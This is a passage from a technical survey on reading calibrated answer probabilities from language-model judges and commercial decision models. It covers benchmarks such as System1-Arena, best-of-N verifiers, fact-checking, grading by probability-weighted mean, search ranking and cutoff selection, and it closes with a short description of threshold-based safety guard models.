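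When the judge answered in one pass, its probabilities worked much better as targets than hard labels of 0 and 1. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the judge reasoned first, the reasoning usually named the better reply, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Assistants trained on them gave more extreme replies.

To fix this, the researchers clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly and 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower one. A target of 99% became 60%, which reduced the log odds from 4.6 to 0.41.

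The clamp limits the damage from false certainty, but it can't recover uncertainty that doesn't show up in a single chain. It also turns 0.70 and 0.99 into the same number. That may be acceptable in training, where errors partly cancel over many thousands of comparisons, but it leaves someone looking for the doubtful cases with little more than a yes or no. Averaging over several chains recovers the uncertainty, but the judge would have to write all of them for every label.

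### Models that return only probabilities

Some companies now sell decision models that never write any reasoning. TypeSafe started this market with Jev on September 14, 2026. TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, previously worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT.

A request to Jev has two parts. The "state" is the material to judge, such as an email or a customer record, and the questions each have a fixed type. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types:

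- A yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls a "noul", returns one number from 0 to 1.
- A choice returns the selected option, a probability for every option and a confidence value.
- A score rates the state against a rubric and also returns probabilities and a confidence value.

Jev evaluates all the questions in a request simultaneously and independently, so the answer to one can't influence another. TypeSafe advises users to split up any question that needs extended reasoning and combine the answers in code. For a startup pitch, for example, it suggests asking separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation.

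This advice moves some of the reasoning from the model to the user, who has to combine the numbers correctly. If a refund requires that an item arrived broken (probability 0.9) and that the customer complained in time (0.8), multiplying gives 0.72, which is right only if the two facts are independent. Depending on how they are related, the probability that both are true could be anything from 0.7 to 0.8.

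Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, says that TypeSafe trained Jev with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, and that every answer comes with calibrated probabilities. He explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", but that describes correct ranking, a weaker property than calibration. In the tests on banking messages and crash reports described earlier, Jev's scores needed opposite corrections on the two tasks.

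Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". Jev can't return anything outside the listed options, but it can still give a high probability to the wrong one.

OpenAI followed within weeks, with a beta of its Decisions API on October 6 and a general release on October 22 (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). The service runs on GPT-6 Luna, a small general-purpose model, and accepts text and images. The general release doubled the limit to 400 questions per request and let users attach images to individual questions. In the entries for the two releases, OpenAI advertises the service as "10x faster" than its usual interface and makes no claim about calibration or thresholds.

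Willison (2026) found in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* that the design was very similar to Jev's, with the same three types of question. When he sent a photo of two pelicans and asked whether it contained any mammals, the service returned a probability of 0.0.

Google followed on November 11 with the Gemini Decisions API, which Choi and Yu (2026) advertise as making "calibrated" decisions and taking up to 1,000 questions in one pass. Microsoft released its first decision model in October and a successor, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, on November 18. Microsoft (2026) says that the newer model is better calibrated, and that this helps developers set their own thresholds for when to act automatically or ask for review. Setting thresholds this way is sounder than using a fixed cutoff, but developers still need labelled cases to choose them.

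| Service | Input | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | Text | $0.042 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | Text and images | $0.10 |
| Gemini Decisions API | Also audio, video and PDFs | $0.10 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | Text and images | $0.042 |

The Gemini details in the table come from *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification* (Owen, 2026). Owen also cites Willison's report that Jev and OpenAI answer yes/no questions with exactly 1.0 or 0.0, while Gemini returned graded values such as 0.92 and 0.05. If Jev and OpenAI always did this, their scores would be no more useful than plain yes/no answers, but others have reported intermediate values from Jev, including 0.92 for a fair coin. Any good model would give extreme scores on easy questions like the one about the pelicans. A user who switches services should still check the spread of scores on real cases before reusing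 an old threshold.

Makers' own comparisons also need checking. In Microsoft's tests on 36 benchmarks, Microsoft-Decision-1 had the highest accuracy, 83.5% against 82.3% for Jev, and ranked third for calibration. On JevBench, an independent leaderboard, it ranked seventh of 14 comparable services, behind Jev and OpenAI. A post on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), reports both results. JevBench has only a few hundred invented questions, so its ranking isn't decisive either.

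Microsoft also tested whether the model's decisions stayed the same when a request was changed. Eight kinds of change reversed an average of 1.3% of decisions, and reversing the order of the options changed none, according to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *速度是GPT-6 Sol的35倍！微软推出高速决策AI模型，36项测试准确率第一*. If this holds outside Microsoft's tests, the model is much steadier than the small open-weight models whose probabilities moved by 20 points when the letters A and B were swapped.

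### How System1-Arena compared thirty models

The broadest independent comparison is System1-Arena, from October 2026. Chen and colleagues collected 92,125 questions from 268 public sources, covering 105 tasks such as spotting phishing, checking whether a patch fixes an issue, and grading another model's answer. The labels came from the original sources and include test results, expert judgments and the outcomes of real events.

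The main comparison uses 78,362 of the questions, from 87 tasks that ask for a judgment about a fixed input. The rest are about single steps in games, robotics and the work of AI agents. A separate part of the benchmark has 138 simulated environments, where each decision affects what happens next.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 models in three groups, and obtained the probabilities differently in each group.

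| Group | Models | How the researchers got the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Closed language models | 7 | The model wrote a probability for every option |
| Open-weight language models | 13 | Token probabilities of the labels, where the answer starts |
| Decision models | 10 | The probabilities that the model or service returned |

The closed models answered all the questions in a request in one reply. The researchers gave any omitted option a probability of 0 and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. The open models got one question per prompt. For yes/no questions, the researchers added the probability of "Yes" to that of "yes", and did the same for "No" and "no". They also recorded the total probability of the labels to check that they were reading the right position.

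The models ran with reasoning turned off wherever possible. Five of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, don't allow this, so they ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

The table gives the results for ten of the models. The Brier scores are on the original scale from 0 to 2, where giving every option the same probability scores 0.5 on a yes/no question and 0.75 on a question with four options. The fourth column is the approximate score each model would get if it always gave its chosen answer a probability of 1, which is twice its error rate.

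| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if always certain | Typical time | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (reasons) | 81.1% | 0.232 | 0.378 | 2.29 s | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra (reasons) | 80.1% | 0.282 | 0.398 | 2.19 s | $15.05 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.4% | 0.340 | 0.452 | 1.45 s | $2.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 0.474 | 0.522 | 0.06 s | 142 GPU-seconds |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 73.0% | 0.343 | 0.540 | 0.23 s | 316 GPU-seconds |
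| Jev | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.548 | 0.32 s | $0.052 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.2% | 0.461 | 0.576 | 1.28 s | $0.143 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 70.9% | 0.369 | 0.582 | 0.30 s | $0.038 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.2% | 0.391 | 0.596 | 0.11 s | 142 GPU-seconds |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 68.6% | 0.424 | 0.628 | 0.14 s | $0.111 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best accuracy and Brier score, but cost about 200 times as much as Jev. Jev was slightly less accurate than Gemma-4-31B, but its probabilities were much better.

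Comparing the two Brier columns shows how much the probabilities add to the hard answers. For Jev, they reduced the score from about 0.55 to 0.35. For Gemma-4-31B, they reduced it only from 0.52 to 0.47, so its token probabilities were not much more useful than its written answers. This fits the earlier finding that it gave its choice a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of the questions. The probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, also an open model read at the answer token, reduced the score by about as much as Jev's did, so poor token probabilities are a problem with particular models and not with the method.

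(The fourth column is approximate because some questions have a spread of human answers as their label, and because an unanswered question counts as wrong for accuracy but as an even guess for the Brier score.)

### A comparison of models and methods at once

The results can't show whether stated confidence is better than token probability, because the closed models all stated their probabilities and the open models all had theirs read from tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 has half the Brier score of Gemma-4-31B, but the difference could come from the model, the reasoning or the way the probability was obtained. Recalibration might also have narrowed the gap.

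Chen and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna both as an ordinary language model and through OpenAI's Decisions API, which runs on it, so the comparison separates the effect of the method from that of the model. When GPT-6 Luna stated its probabilities in text, they had a Brier score of 0.461. The Decisions API, which reads the probabilities directly, had a better score of 0.424, even though it was less accurate. The API was also about nine times as fast, close to OpenAI's figure of ten.

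More than half of the API's loss in accuracy came from the four tasks on subjective judgments, where it got 38.3% right and GPT-6 Luna got 69.0%. Refusals may be part of the reason. The API refused the same requests every time, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

Other pairs show the effect of specialized training, which improved two models and made a third worse. Microsoft built its first decision model from the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B, and the training raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and lowered the Brier score by 0.091. The vLLM Semantic Router Team built Decision-2.0-Vega-27B from Qwen3.8-27B, raising accuracy by 2.9 points and lowering the Brier score by 0.048. CLM-v0.1-8B, built from Qwen3-8B, was 17.8 points less accurate than the original, and its Brier score was slightly worse.

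### More accurate answers with worse probabilities

System1-Arena also tested the effect of reasoning while keeping the model and the method of reading probabilities the same. Four open models each wrote one chain of thought per question, up to 2,048 tokens long. System1-Arena then cut each chain at several lengths, closed it, and read the label probabilities at the next position. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B.

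| | No reasoning | Up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.2% | 75.6% |
| Average confidence in the chosen answer | 81.4% | 97.4% |
| Brier score | 0.391 | 0.430 |

With reasoning, accuracy rose by 5.4 points but confidence rose by 16, so the model's overconfidence grew from about 11 points to about 22. By the same estimate as before, a Qwen3.8-27B that was always certain of its reasoned answers would have a Brier score of 0.49. Its actual probabilities reduced the score by only 0.06, compared with about 0.20 without reasoning.

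This result is expected from the argument about single chains. The experiment used one chain per question. Averaging over ten would have lowered the Brier score wherever the chains disagreed, but finding out by how much would require running them.

The three closed models that had to reason didn't show the same collapse, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the best Brier score of all. They stated a probability for each option after reasoning, so they could still write 0.7 when their reasoning favored one answer. Stating the probability may therefore be an alternative to sampling many chains that takes less compute. The evidence is indirect, because these are also the strongest models and no one tested Qwen3.8-27B this way. Stated confidence can also bunch at high values, which is common in weaker models.

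A short chain of reasoning can make a model less accurate than no reasoning at all. When the researchers cut the chains at 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 56.3%, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B lost 4.6 points. The prompt caused part of the drop. Even with an empty chain, switching DiffusionGemma to its reasoning mode lowered its accuracy by 13.5 points, because the model often continued reasoning instead of answering. A developer who limits reasoning to save money should therefore compare the result with reasoning turned off. With the full 2,048 tokens, three of the four models became more accurate than Jev.

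*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found a related trade-off in detecting unsafe content and hallucinations. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when false alarms had to be very rare, models caught more of the true cases by answering without reasoning. Token probabilities also worked much better than stated confidence in this setting.

Ties are one way this can happen. Suppose a model reasons about 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and gives a score of 1.00 to 90 harmful messages and 200 harmless ones. Its accuracy is 97.9%, but a team that can review only 50 messages can't use the score to choose among the 290, and a random 50 would include about 16 harmful ones. A one-pass score with more errors overall could be more useful to the team if its highest values were nearly all harmful messages.

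### Where reasoning is worth the cost

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Jev varied a great deal between types of question.

| Type of question | Claude Opus 5.5 | Jev | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and moderation | 86.2% | 86.7% | −0.5 |
| Retrieval, ranking and matching | 78.8% | 77.0% | 1.8 |
| Dialogue | 76.5% | 73.2% | 3.3 |
| Text classification | 79.7% | 73.0% | 6.7 |
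| Knowledge and reasoning | 91.6% | 81.9% | 9.7 |
| Code | 82.0% | 65.9% | 16.1 |
| Tables and logs | 95.2% | 78.7% | 16.5 |
| Forecasting | 61.6% | 44.1% | 17.5 |

The difference between Jev and Claude Opus 5.5 is small where a careful reader could answer at a glance, and large where the answer takes several steps, such as adding up a column or tracing a program. Reasoning explains only part of it, because Opus is probably also a much larger model. GPT-6 Sol answered without reasoning and got 87.9% of the table questions right, which is closer to Opus's score than to Jev's.

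A decision model can answer the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a reasoning model. If Jev passed on 20% of its requests to Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per 1,000 requests would be $0.052 + 0.2 × $10.38 = $2.13, about a fifth of the cost of using Opus for all of them. This works only if most of Jev's mistakes are among the cases it passes on, which the user can check by measuring AUROC over right and wrong answers.

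One-pass judgment was weaker when later decisions depended on earlier ones. In the simulated environments, a model chose one action at a time from a list to complete a task, such as making a purchase in a web shop or repairing a program. The table compares accuracy on single recorded steps with success at whole tasks.

| Model | Single steps | Whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 32.9% |
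| GPT-6 Luna | 69.1% | 22.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 26.5% |
| Jev | 67.8% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 67.2% | 16.9% |

Three models had the same accuracy on single steps but very different success rates. An early mistake can lead to situations that never occur in recorded examples of good work, and some models may recover from it better than others. Small errors also add up quickly, so a model that chose correctly on 95% of steps and could never recover from a mistake would complete only 36% of 20-step tasks.

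Jev also gave no answer to 13.2% of the single-step questions. These counted as wrong, so its accuracy on the questions it did answer was higher than the table's figure. Chen and colleagues did not shorten any inputs for Jev, so some may have been too long for the service.

Speed can matter as much as accuracy in some of these environments. The driving and flying simulations advanced while the model produced its answer, by an amount based on that model's usual response time. A model that reasons for two seconds while driving at 20 meters per second would act on a view of the road from 40 meters back.

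Many of the benchmark's public datasets are several years old, so models may have seen the answers in training. Each model that writes its answers gave only one per request, so the results don't show how much the answers would vary from run to run. The times for hosted services include network delay, which makes them hard to compare with the times for models running on a local machine.

### When a service shows no probabilities

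With some of the strongest models, users can't get a one-pass answer or a token probability. For example, OpenAI doesn't let users turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, read its log probabilities or change its temperature. Users can then only ask the model to state a probability, sample its answer repeatedly, or ask it to compare cases.

Repeated sampling gives the average over chains described earlier, because each call generates a new chain. Ten calls to GPT-6 Astra per case would cost about $150 per 1,000 cases at the System1-Arena rate. The scores are also coarse, so most clear cases tie.

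A tournament replaces the yes/no question with a comparison. Instead of asking whether each email is phishing, the user shows the model two emails and asks which is more likely to be phishing. Each reply is still a single hard answer, but many of them together give every email a finely graded score. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(email i wins against email j) = σ(s_i − s_j)

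where s_i and s_j are the scores of the two emails and σ is the same function as in Platt scaling. If one email wins three of four comparisons with another, the odds are 3 to 1, so the best estimate of the difference in their scores is ln 3 = 1.10. With many emails, a program finds the set of scores that fits all the results best.

The number of calls depends on how many pairs the user compares. A hundred emails make 4,950 pairs, but comparing each email with ten others takes only 500. Models can favor whichever item comes first. Asking about each pair in both orders helps correct for this and brings the total to 1,000 calls. That is ten calls per email, the same as sampling ten yes/no answers for each.

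Comparing an obvious scam with a note from a colleague adds little information because the result is predictable. After a first round of random pairs, matching emails with similar scores gives more information per call. An email that has won all its comparisons would get an infinitely high score, so a small number of fictitious wins and losses, such as half of each, is usually added to every email's record.

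Comparisons also avoid the lean towards "yes" or "no", because neither word is an option. However, the scores have no zero point, since adding 5 to every score leaves all the predicted results unchanged. One email would rank first even in a set of 100 harmless ones, so you can't tell from the scores how many of the emails are phishing.

The user can turn the ranking into decisions by adding emails with known labels to the tournament and seeing where they rank. Platt scaling on those labelled cases converts the scores into probabilities, as it does for the log odds of "yes".

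## Checking, grading and ranking with answer probabilities

Developers often use answer probabilities to check solutions and claims, grade text, rank search results and filter unsafe content. Much of this work involves comparing many items. When two items get the same written answer, such as "yes" or a grade of 4, developers can often still rank them by the probabilities behind that answer.

### Checking solutions to problems

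A model that solves a math problem on only some attempts is still useful if something can pick out a correct attempt. In the best-of-N method, a model writes N solutions, a second model called a verifier scores them, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. Only the order of the scores within each problem matters, so the verifier doesn't need to be calibrated.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Their verifier reads the problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?":

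score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

Google's Gemma models were fine-tuned to write "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. The score is the probability of the "Yes" token, without rescaling. The lack of rescaling should matter little here, because the training taught the models to answer with one of these two words.

Verifiers at the time usually had an extra output that gave a correctness score directly. Using the probability of "Yes" from a single pass as the score worked about as well or slightly better. The gains were large when the verifier reasoned before answering. It wrote out 32 separate checks of each solution, and the researchers averaged the probability of "Yes" over them. This raised the share of grade-school math problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

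In one of these problems, a man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 and two other services that cost $10 each before a 20% discount. He saves $34, but the proposed solution treats $10 as the combined price of the other two services and gives $42. The conventional verifier scored this solution at 0.999, and the reasoning verifier at 0.0015. On a harder algebra problem with a mistake in one step, the scores were 0.827 and 0.438. An average of 0.438 over 32 checks would result from 14 approvals and 18 rejections, so many of the checks probably missed the mistake.

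Reasoning helped more on harder questions. Its advantage over the conventional verifier was 0.5 percentage points on elementary math and 3.5 points on abstract algebra. But choosing among 32 solutions with 32 checks each means writing 1,024 checks, while one-pass scoring needs one token per solution, or 32 in total. A user could use the computation for those checks to write more solutions instead, so *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) counts the computation for both writing and checking solutions.

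When a problem is hard, one long check also works better than several short ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models find wrong steps in answers to difficult math problems. With more reasoning, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B improved from 61.5 to 74.6 on a measure that balances accuracy on correct and incorrect steps. Sampling more checks in parallel did not help substantially.

Verifier scores can also guide training. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) bases the reward for a model's answer on a verifier's confidence, to make training more robust when the right answer is noisy or ambiguous.

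### Deciding when a claim needs evidence

Automatic fact-checkers often search for evidence on every claim, including claims that a model could judge from memory. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, use token probabilities to decide when to search. The model judges whether a claim is true or false, and the system adds up the probabilities of the tokens for each verdict:

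certainty = |P(true) − P(false)|

If the two probabilities sum to 1, a P(true) of 0.95 or 0.05 gives a certainty of 0.90, and a P(true) of 0.5 gives zero.

The method makes an exception when the two most probable tokens stand for the same verdict, and sets the certainty to 1. This can make the certainty far too high. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" has 0.25, "False" has 0.24 and "false" has 0.21. The totals for the two verdicts are 0.55 and 0.45, so the formula would give their difference, 0.10, as the certainty, but the exception gives 1. Using the difference in every case would avoid the problem.

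A second score measures consistency. The model explains the claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false. Another model then estimates how strongly the explanations contradict each other. If the first model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it should mention Canberra in both explanations, even if the claim names Sydney. The next step depends on both scores.

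| Certainty | Consistency | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answer without searching |
| High | Low | Search for evidence on the points where the explanations conflict |
| Low | High | Identify the missing information and search for it |
| Low | Low | Search repeatedly until there is enough evidence |

The combined score was better calibrated than stated confidence. Its ECE was 0.129 compared with 0.235 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, and 0.208 compared with 0.394 for GPT-4o-mini on claims that require several facts. Replacing the stated confidence in an earlier fact-checker with the combined score, while keeping the same search module, also improved the verdicts for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. These gains come from certainty and consistency together, so they don't show how well token probabilities would do alone.

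### Checking a claim against its source

Other systems already have the evidence and must check whether it supports a claim. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims, each with a source document and a human label. The main measure averages the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims within each of 11 datasets, then averages the results across datasets. Jev scored 73.3% and Astra 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Checking 1,000 claims cost $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with Astra.

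However, they made different errors. Jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims, and Astra approved 14.1%. Jev also called more claims supported overall (58.4% against 49.7%), so a higher threshold would make it approve fewer unsupported claims, but it would also reject more supported ones. Users can't adjust Astra in the same way because OpenAI doesn't provide its token probabilities.

A user can also use Jev's probability to leave doubtful claims unanswered. The table shows how the results change as the user requires more confidence. Both error measures are calculated only on the claims that Jev still answers.

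| Claims answered | Approved claims that were supported | Unsupported claims approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 82.8% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 55.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35.2% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

When Do Rosario and Atef passed the doubtful claims, about a third of the total, to Astra, accuracy was 74.1% and the cost was $2.92 per 1,000 claims. Passing on the same share at random worked just as well. One reason is that the two models were about equally accurate, so a random mixture of their answers is about as accurate as either model alone.

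Jev's probability was also less useful for finding Jev's mistakes than for judging the claims. Its AUROC was 0.868 for separating supported from unsupported claims, but only 0.722 for separating Jev's right answers from its wrong ones. Jev made some mistakes with high confidence. For example, 29% of the claims it gave a probability of about 0.05 were supported. A developer who plans to pass doubtful cases to a stronger model should therefore compare the results with those from passing on randomly chosen cases.

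When the researchers chose the threshold on the same claims they used for scoring, the combined system appeared to be 75.8% accurate instead of 74.1%.

### Grading with the average instead of the most likely grade

A judge model that grades text on a scale from 1 to 5 has a probability for each grade. Greedy decoding writes the most likely grade, known as the mode. The alternative is to weight every grade by its probability:

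mean grade = Σ_g g × P(g)

Suppose a judge gives these probabilities to the grades of two answers.

| Grade | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| **Most likely grade** | **4** | **4** |
| **Mean grade** | **3.6** | **4.4** |

The written grades are tied, but the second answer is clearly better by mean grade. In the simplest case, a yes/no question, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, so the mean is P(yes) and the mode is the hard yes/no answer.

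G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading text with GPT-4, used this kind of average but did not compare it with the most likely grade. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two using four judge models. Each test case had two answers, one of which people preferred. A judge earned one point for favoring that answer and half a point for a tie. Across different tasks and prompts, the average did better than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons.

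The table gives accuracy on the RewardBench test when the judges graded each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 9. The judges either gave the grade immediately or wrote a brief explanation first.

| Judge model | Mode, explanation first | Mean, explanation first | Mode, grade only | Mean, grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
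| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's most likely grades were tied in 17% of cases, and the mean was right in 72% of those. Since a tie earns half a point, the expected gain is 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives an expected gain of 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1.

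When GPT-4o graded on a finer scale, from 1 to 99, its most likely grades were still tied in 20% of cases. Stated confidences similarly bunch at a few values.

Writing an explanation first narrowed the distribution of grades, so the mean moved closer to the mode. GPT-4o's grades had an average standard deviation of about 10% of the scale without an explanation and 4% with one. But explanations helped smaller judges choose the better of two answers directly. Llama's accuracy rose from 68.6% without an explanation to 74.2% with one, while GPT-4o's fell from 90.5% to 88.6%. The researchers tested only brief explanations with models from 2023 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence about models trained to reason at length.

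Averaging also helps when a judge favors whichever answer comes first. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 of being better when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The judge's written verdicts contradict each other and count as a tie, but the average probability of 0.6 favors A. In one test with Llama, combining the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

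### Comparing long attempts at a task

An average can still add information after reasoning if the scale has many levels. Kwok, Li and colleagues tested this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) on records of AI agents carrying out computer tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash analyzed two attempts, then graded each on a 20-point scale. The grades were letters so that each was a single token.

With ordinary written grades, 27% of comparisons were ties. Successful attempts scored higher than failed ones 73.1% of the time when the score used a single grade token, and 77.5% of the time when it averaged over 20. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised this rate from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining grades for three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them.

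Choosing the best of many attempts doesn't require comparing every pair. Kwok and colleagues first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare neighbors, so that each attempt appears once in first position and once in second. They then compare each of the top few with every other attempt. With 20 attempts and a top three, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

### Scoring research papers

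In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) tested averaging on 96,800 journal articles. GPT-4o-mini read each article's title and abstract and scored it on the four-star scale of the UK's national research assessment, where four stars means world leading. The assessors' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so the researchers compared the model's scores with the average score of the department that submitted each article. This substitute is rough because a department's articles vary in quality, but it was the same for every method.

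They compared the written score from an earlier prompt, which let the model discuss the article first, with two ways of getting probabilities. In the first, they asked the model to write a percentage for each of the four scores. In the second, they asked for a score alone and read the token probabilities for that score and its alternatives. In one reply of "3*", the probabilities were 0.9968 for 3, 0.0032 for 2 and 0.00005 for 4, which gives a weighted mean of 2.997. For another article, they were 0.82 for 3 and 0.18 for 4, which gives 3.18.

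The token-probability mean had the highest correlation with the departmental scores in 24 of 34 fields, which together contained 98% of the articles. The improvement over the earlier prompt was small, and the method was best in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields. The short prompt's written score did worse than the earlier prompt's, so the gain came from the probabilities, not the new wording.

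The written percentages did much worse. In the health and life sciences, more than half the replies gave the same figures: 10% for one star, 20% for two, 40% for three and 30% for four. These articles all get the same mean score, 2.9, so it can't be used to rank them. The percentages also didn't match the model's own scoring, because it gave these articles three stars more than 90% of the time.

Small differences between token-probability means aren't reliable. Five identical requests about one article gave means between 3.08 and 3.18, so a gap of 0.1 between two articles could easily be noise. Averaging a few requests for each article reduces this noise.

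### Ranking search results

A search engine can rank documents by the P(yes) a model gives when asked whether each one is relevant to a query. In *Beyond Yes and No* (2023), Zhuang, Qin and colleagues instead gave the model several labels, such as "Not Relevant", "Somewhat Relevant" and "Highly Relevant", and ranked documents by the mean of the labels' scores, weighted by probability, as in grading.

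The researchers measured the quality of the top ten results with nDCG@10, which weights relevant documents more heavily near the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. For FLAN-UL2, an open model from Google, finer labels raised the average nDCG@10 over eight collections from 0.459 to between 0.485 and 0.490. Using more than about four levels brought no further improvement. Another Google model scored 0.499 when the researchers used label probabilities and 0.399 when they used the label the model wrote.

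*Beyond Ranking*, the successor from November 2026, reports somewhat lower scores for FLAN-UL2 but the same overall pattern. It also shows why the written labels are a poor basis for ranking. On a collection of COVID-19 research, FLAN-UL2 wrote the lowest label for 4,793 of 5,000 query-document pairs, so most documents were tied and the result depended heavily on how the researchers broke the ties.

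Finer labels made less difference to decision models.

| Model | nDCG@10, two labels | nDCG@10, three labels |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.436 | 0.474 |
| Clef Flash | 0.495 | 0.502 |
| Jev | 0.528 | 0.520 |
| Perplexity's Decider | 0.542 | 0.548 |

Jev returns probabilities with only two decimals, which also creates ties. When ties were broken at random instead of by keyword match, the third label improved Jev's ranking by 0.011. For these models, a yes/no question is nearly as good as a graded one.

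Some systems use the probabilities only for ranking. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), for example, describes a system that sorts documents by Jev's raw probability that each is relevant to a scientific claim. Its developers did not set a threshold or test whether the probabilities were accurate.

### Deciding how many results to keep

A system that passes documents to a language model also has to decide where to cut the list, because each document adds to the cost and irrelevant ones can mislead the model. The values of the probabilities matter for this decision. *Beyond Ranking* compared the probabilities with human judgments of 2,786 query-passage pairs from a 2021 test. Only 66% of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. Jev also returned exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 pairs and was wrong on 158 of those.

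Platt scaling removed much of the error. The researchers fitted its two parameters on 2,257 pairs from a 2019 test and applied them unchanged to the 2021 test, which used a different collection of passages.

| Model | Brier score, raw | Brier score, corrected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.237 | 0.171 | 0.831 |
| Clef Flash | 0.202 | 0.172 | 0.836 |
| Jev | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.861 |
| Perplexity's Decider | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.878 |

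Jev's expected calibration error fell from 0.211 to 0.100, but its high scores were still somewhat too high. After correction, the two models that ranked the passages best also had the best Brier scores.

The correction also made the question's wording matter less. The researchers had given Jev the official four-level instructions for human assessors. With a simple two-level question, its raw Brier score was much worse, at 0.322, but a separate correction for that question lowered it to 0.156.

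On four collections from other domains, however, the correction fitted in 2019 raised Jev's average Brier score from 0.197 to 0.214. These collections also counted partly relevant documents as relevant, which may explain some of the increase.

With calibrated probabilities, a system can choose the cutoff separately for each query. If p_i is the probability that the document in position i is relevant, the expected number of relevant documents among the first k is the sum of their probabilities. Putting these sums into the formula for F1 gives

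estimated F1 = 2 × (p_1 + … + p_k) / (k + sum of all p_i)

The system keeps the k documents that make this value highest. Suppose four documents have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 2.1. The estimated F1 is 0.58 for one document, 0.83 for two, 0.78 for three and 0.69 for four, so the system keeps two. If the same documents had inflated scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, the system would keep all four, even though their order is unchanged.

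On the 2021 test, this rule gave Jev an average F1 of 0.638 with corrected probabilities and 0.618 with raw ones. Always keeping the top ten gave 0.506. A single threshold tuned on the 2019 pairs gave 0.630, about as good as the rule. The best possible cutoff for each query would have given 0.778.

### Safety filters

Chat services often use a separate model, called a guard, to detect harmful requests and replies. Google's ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates a policy, and Meta's Llama Guard labels a text "safe" or "unsafe". A service can read the probability of "Yes" or "unsafe" from either model and block the text if it is above a threshold.

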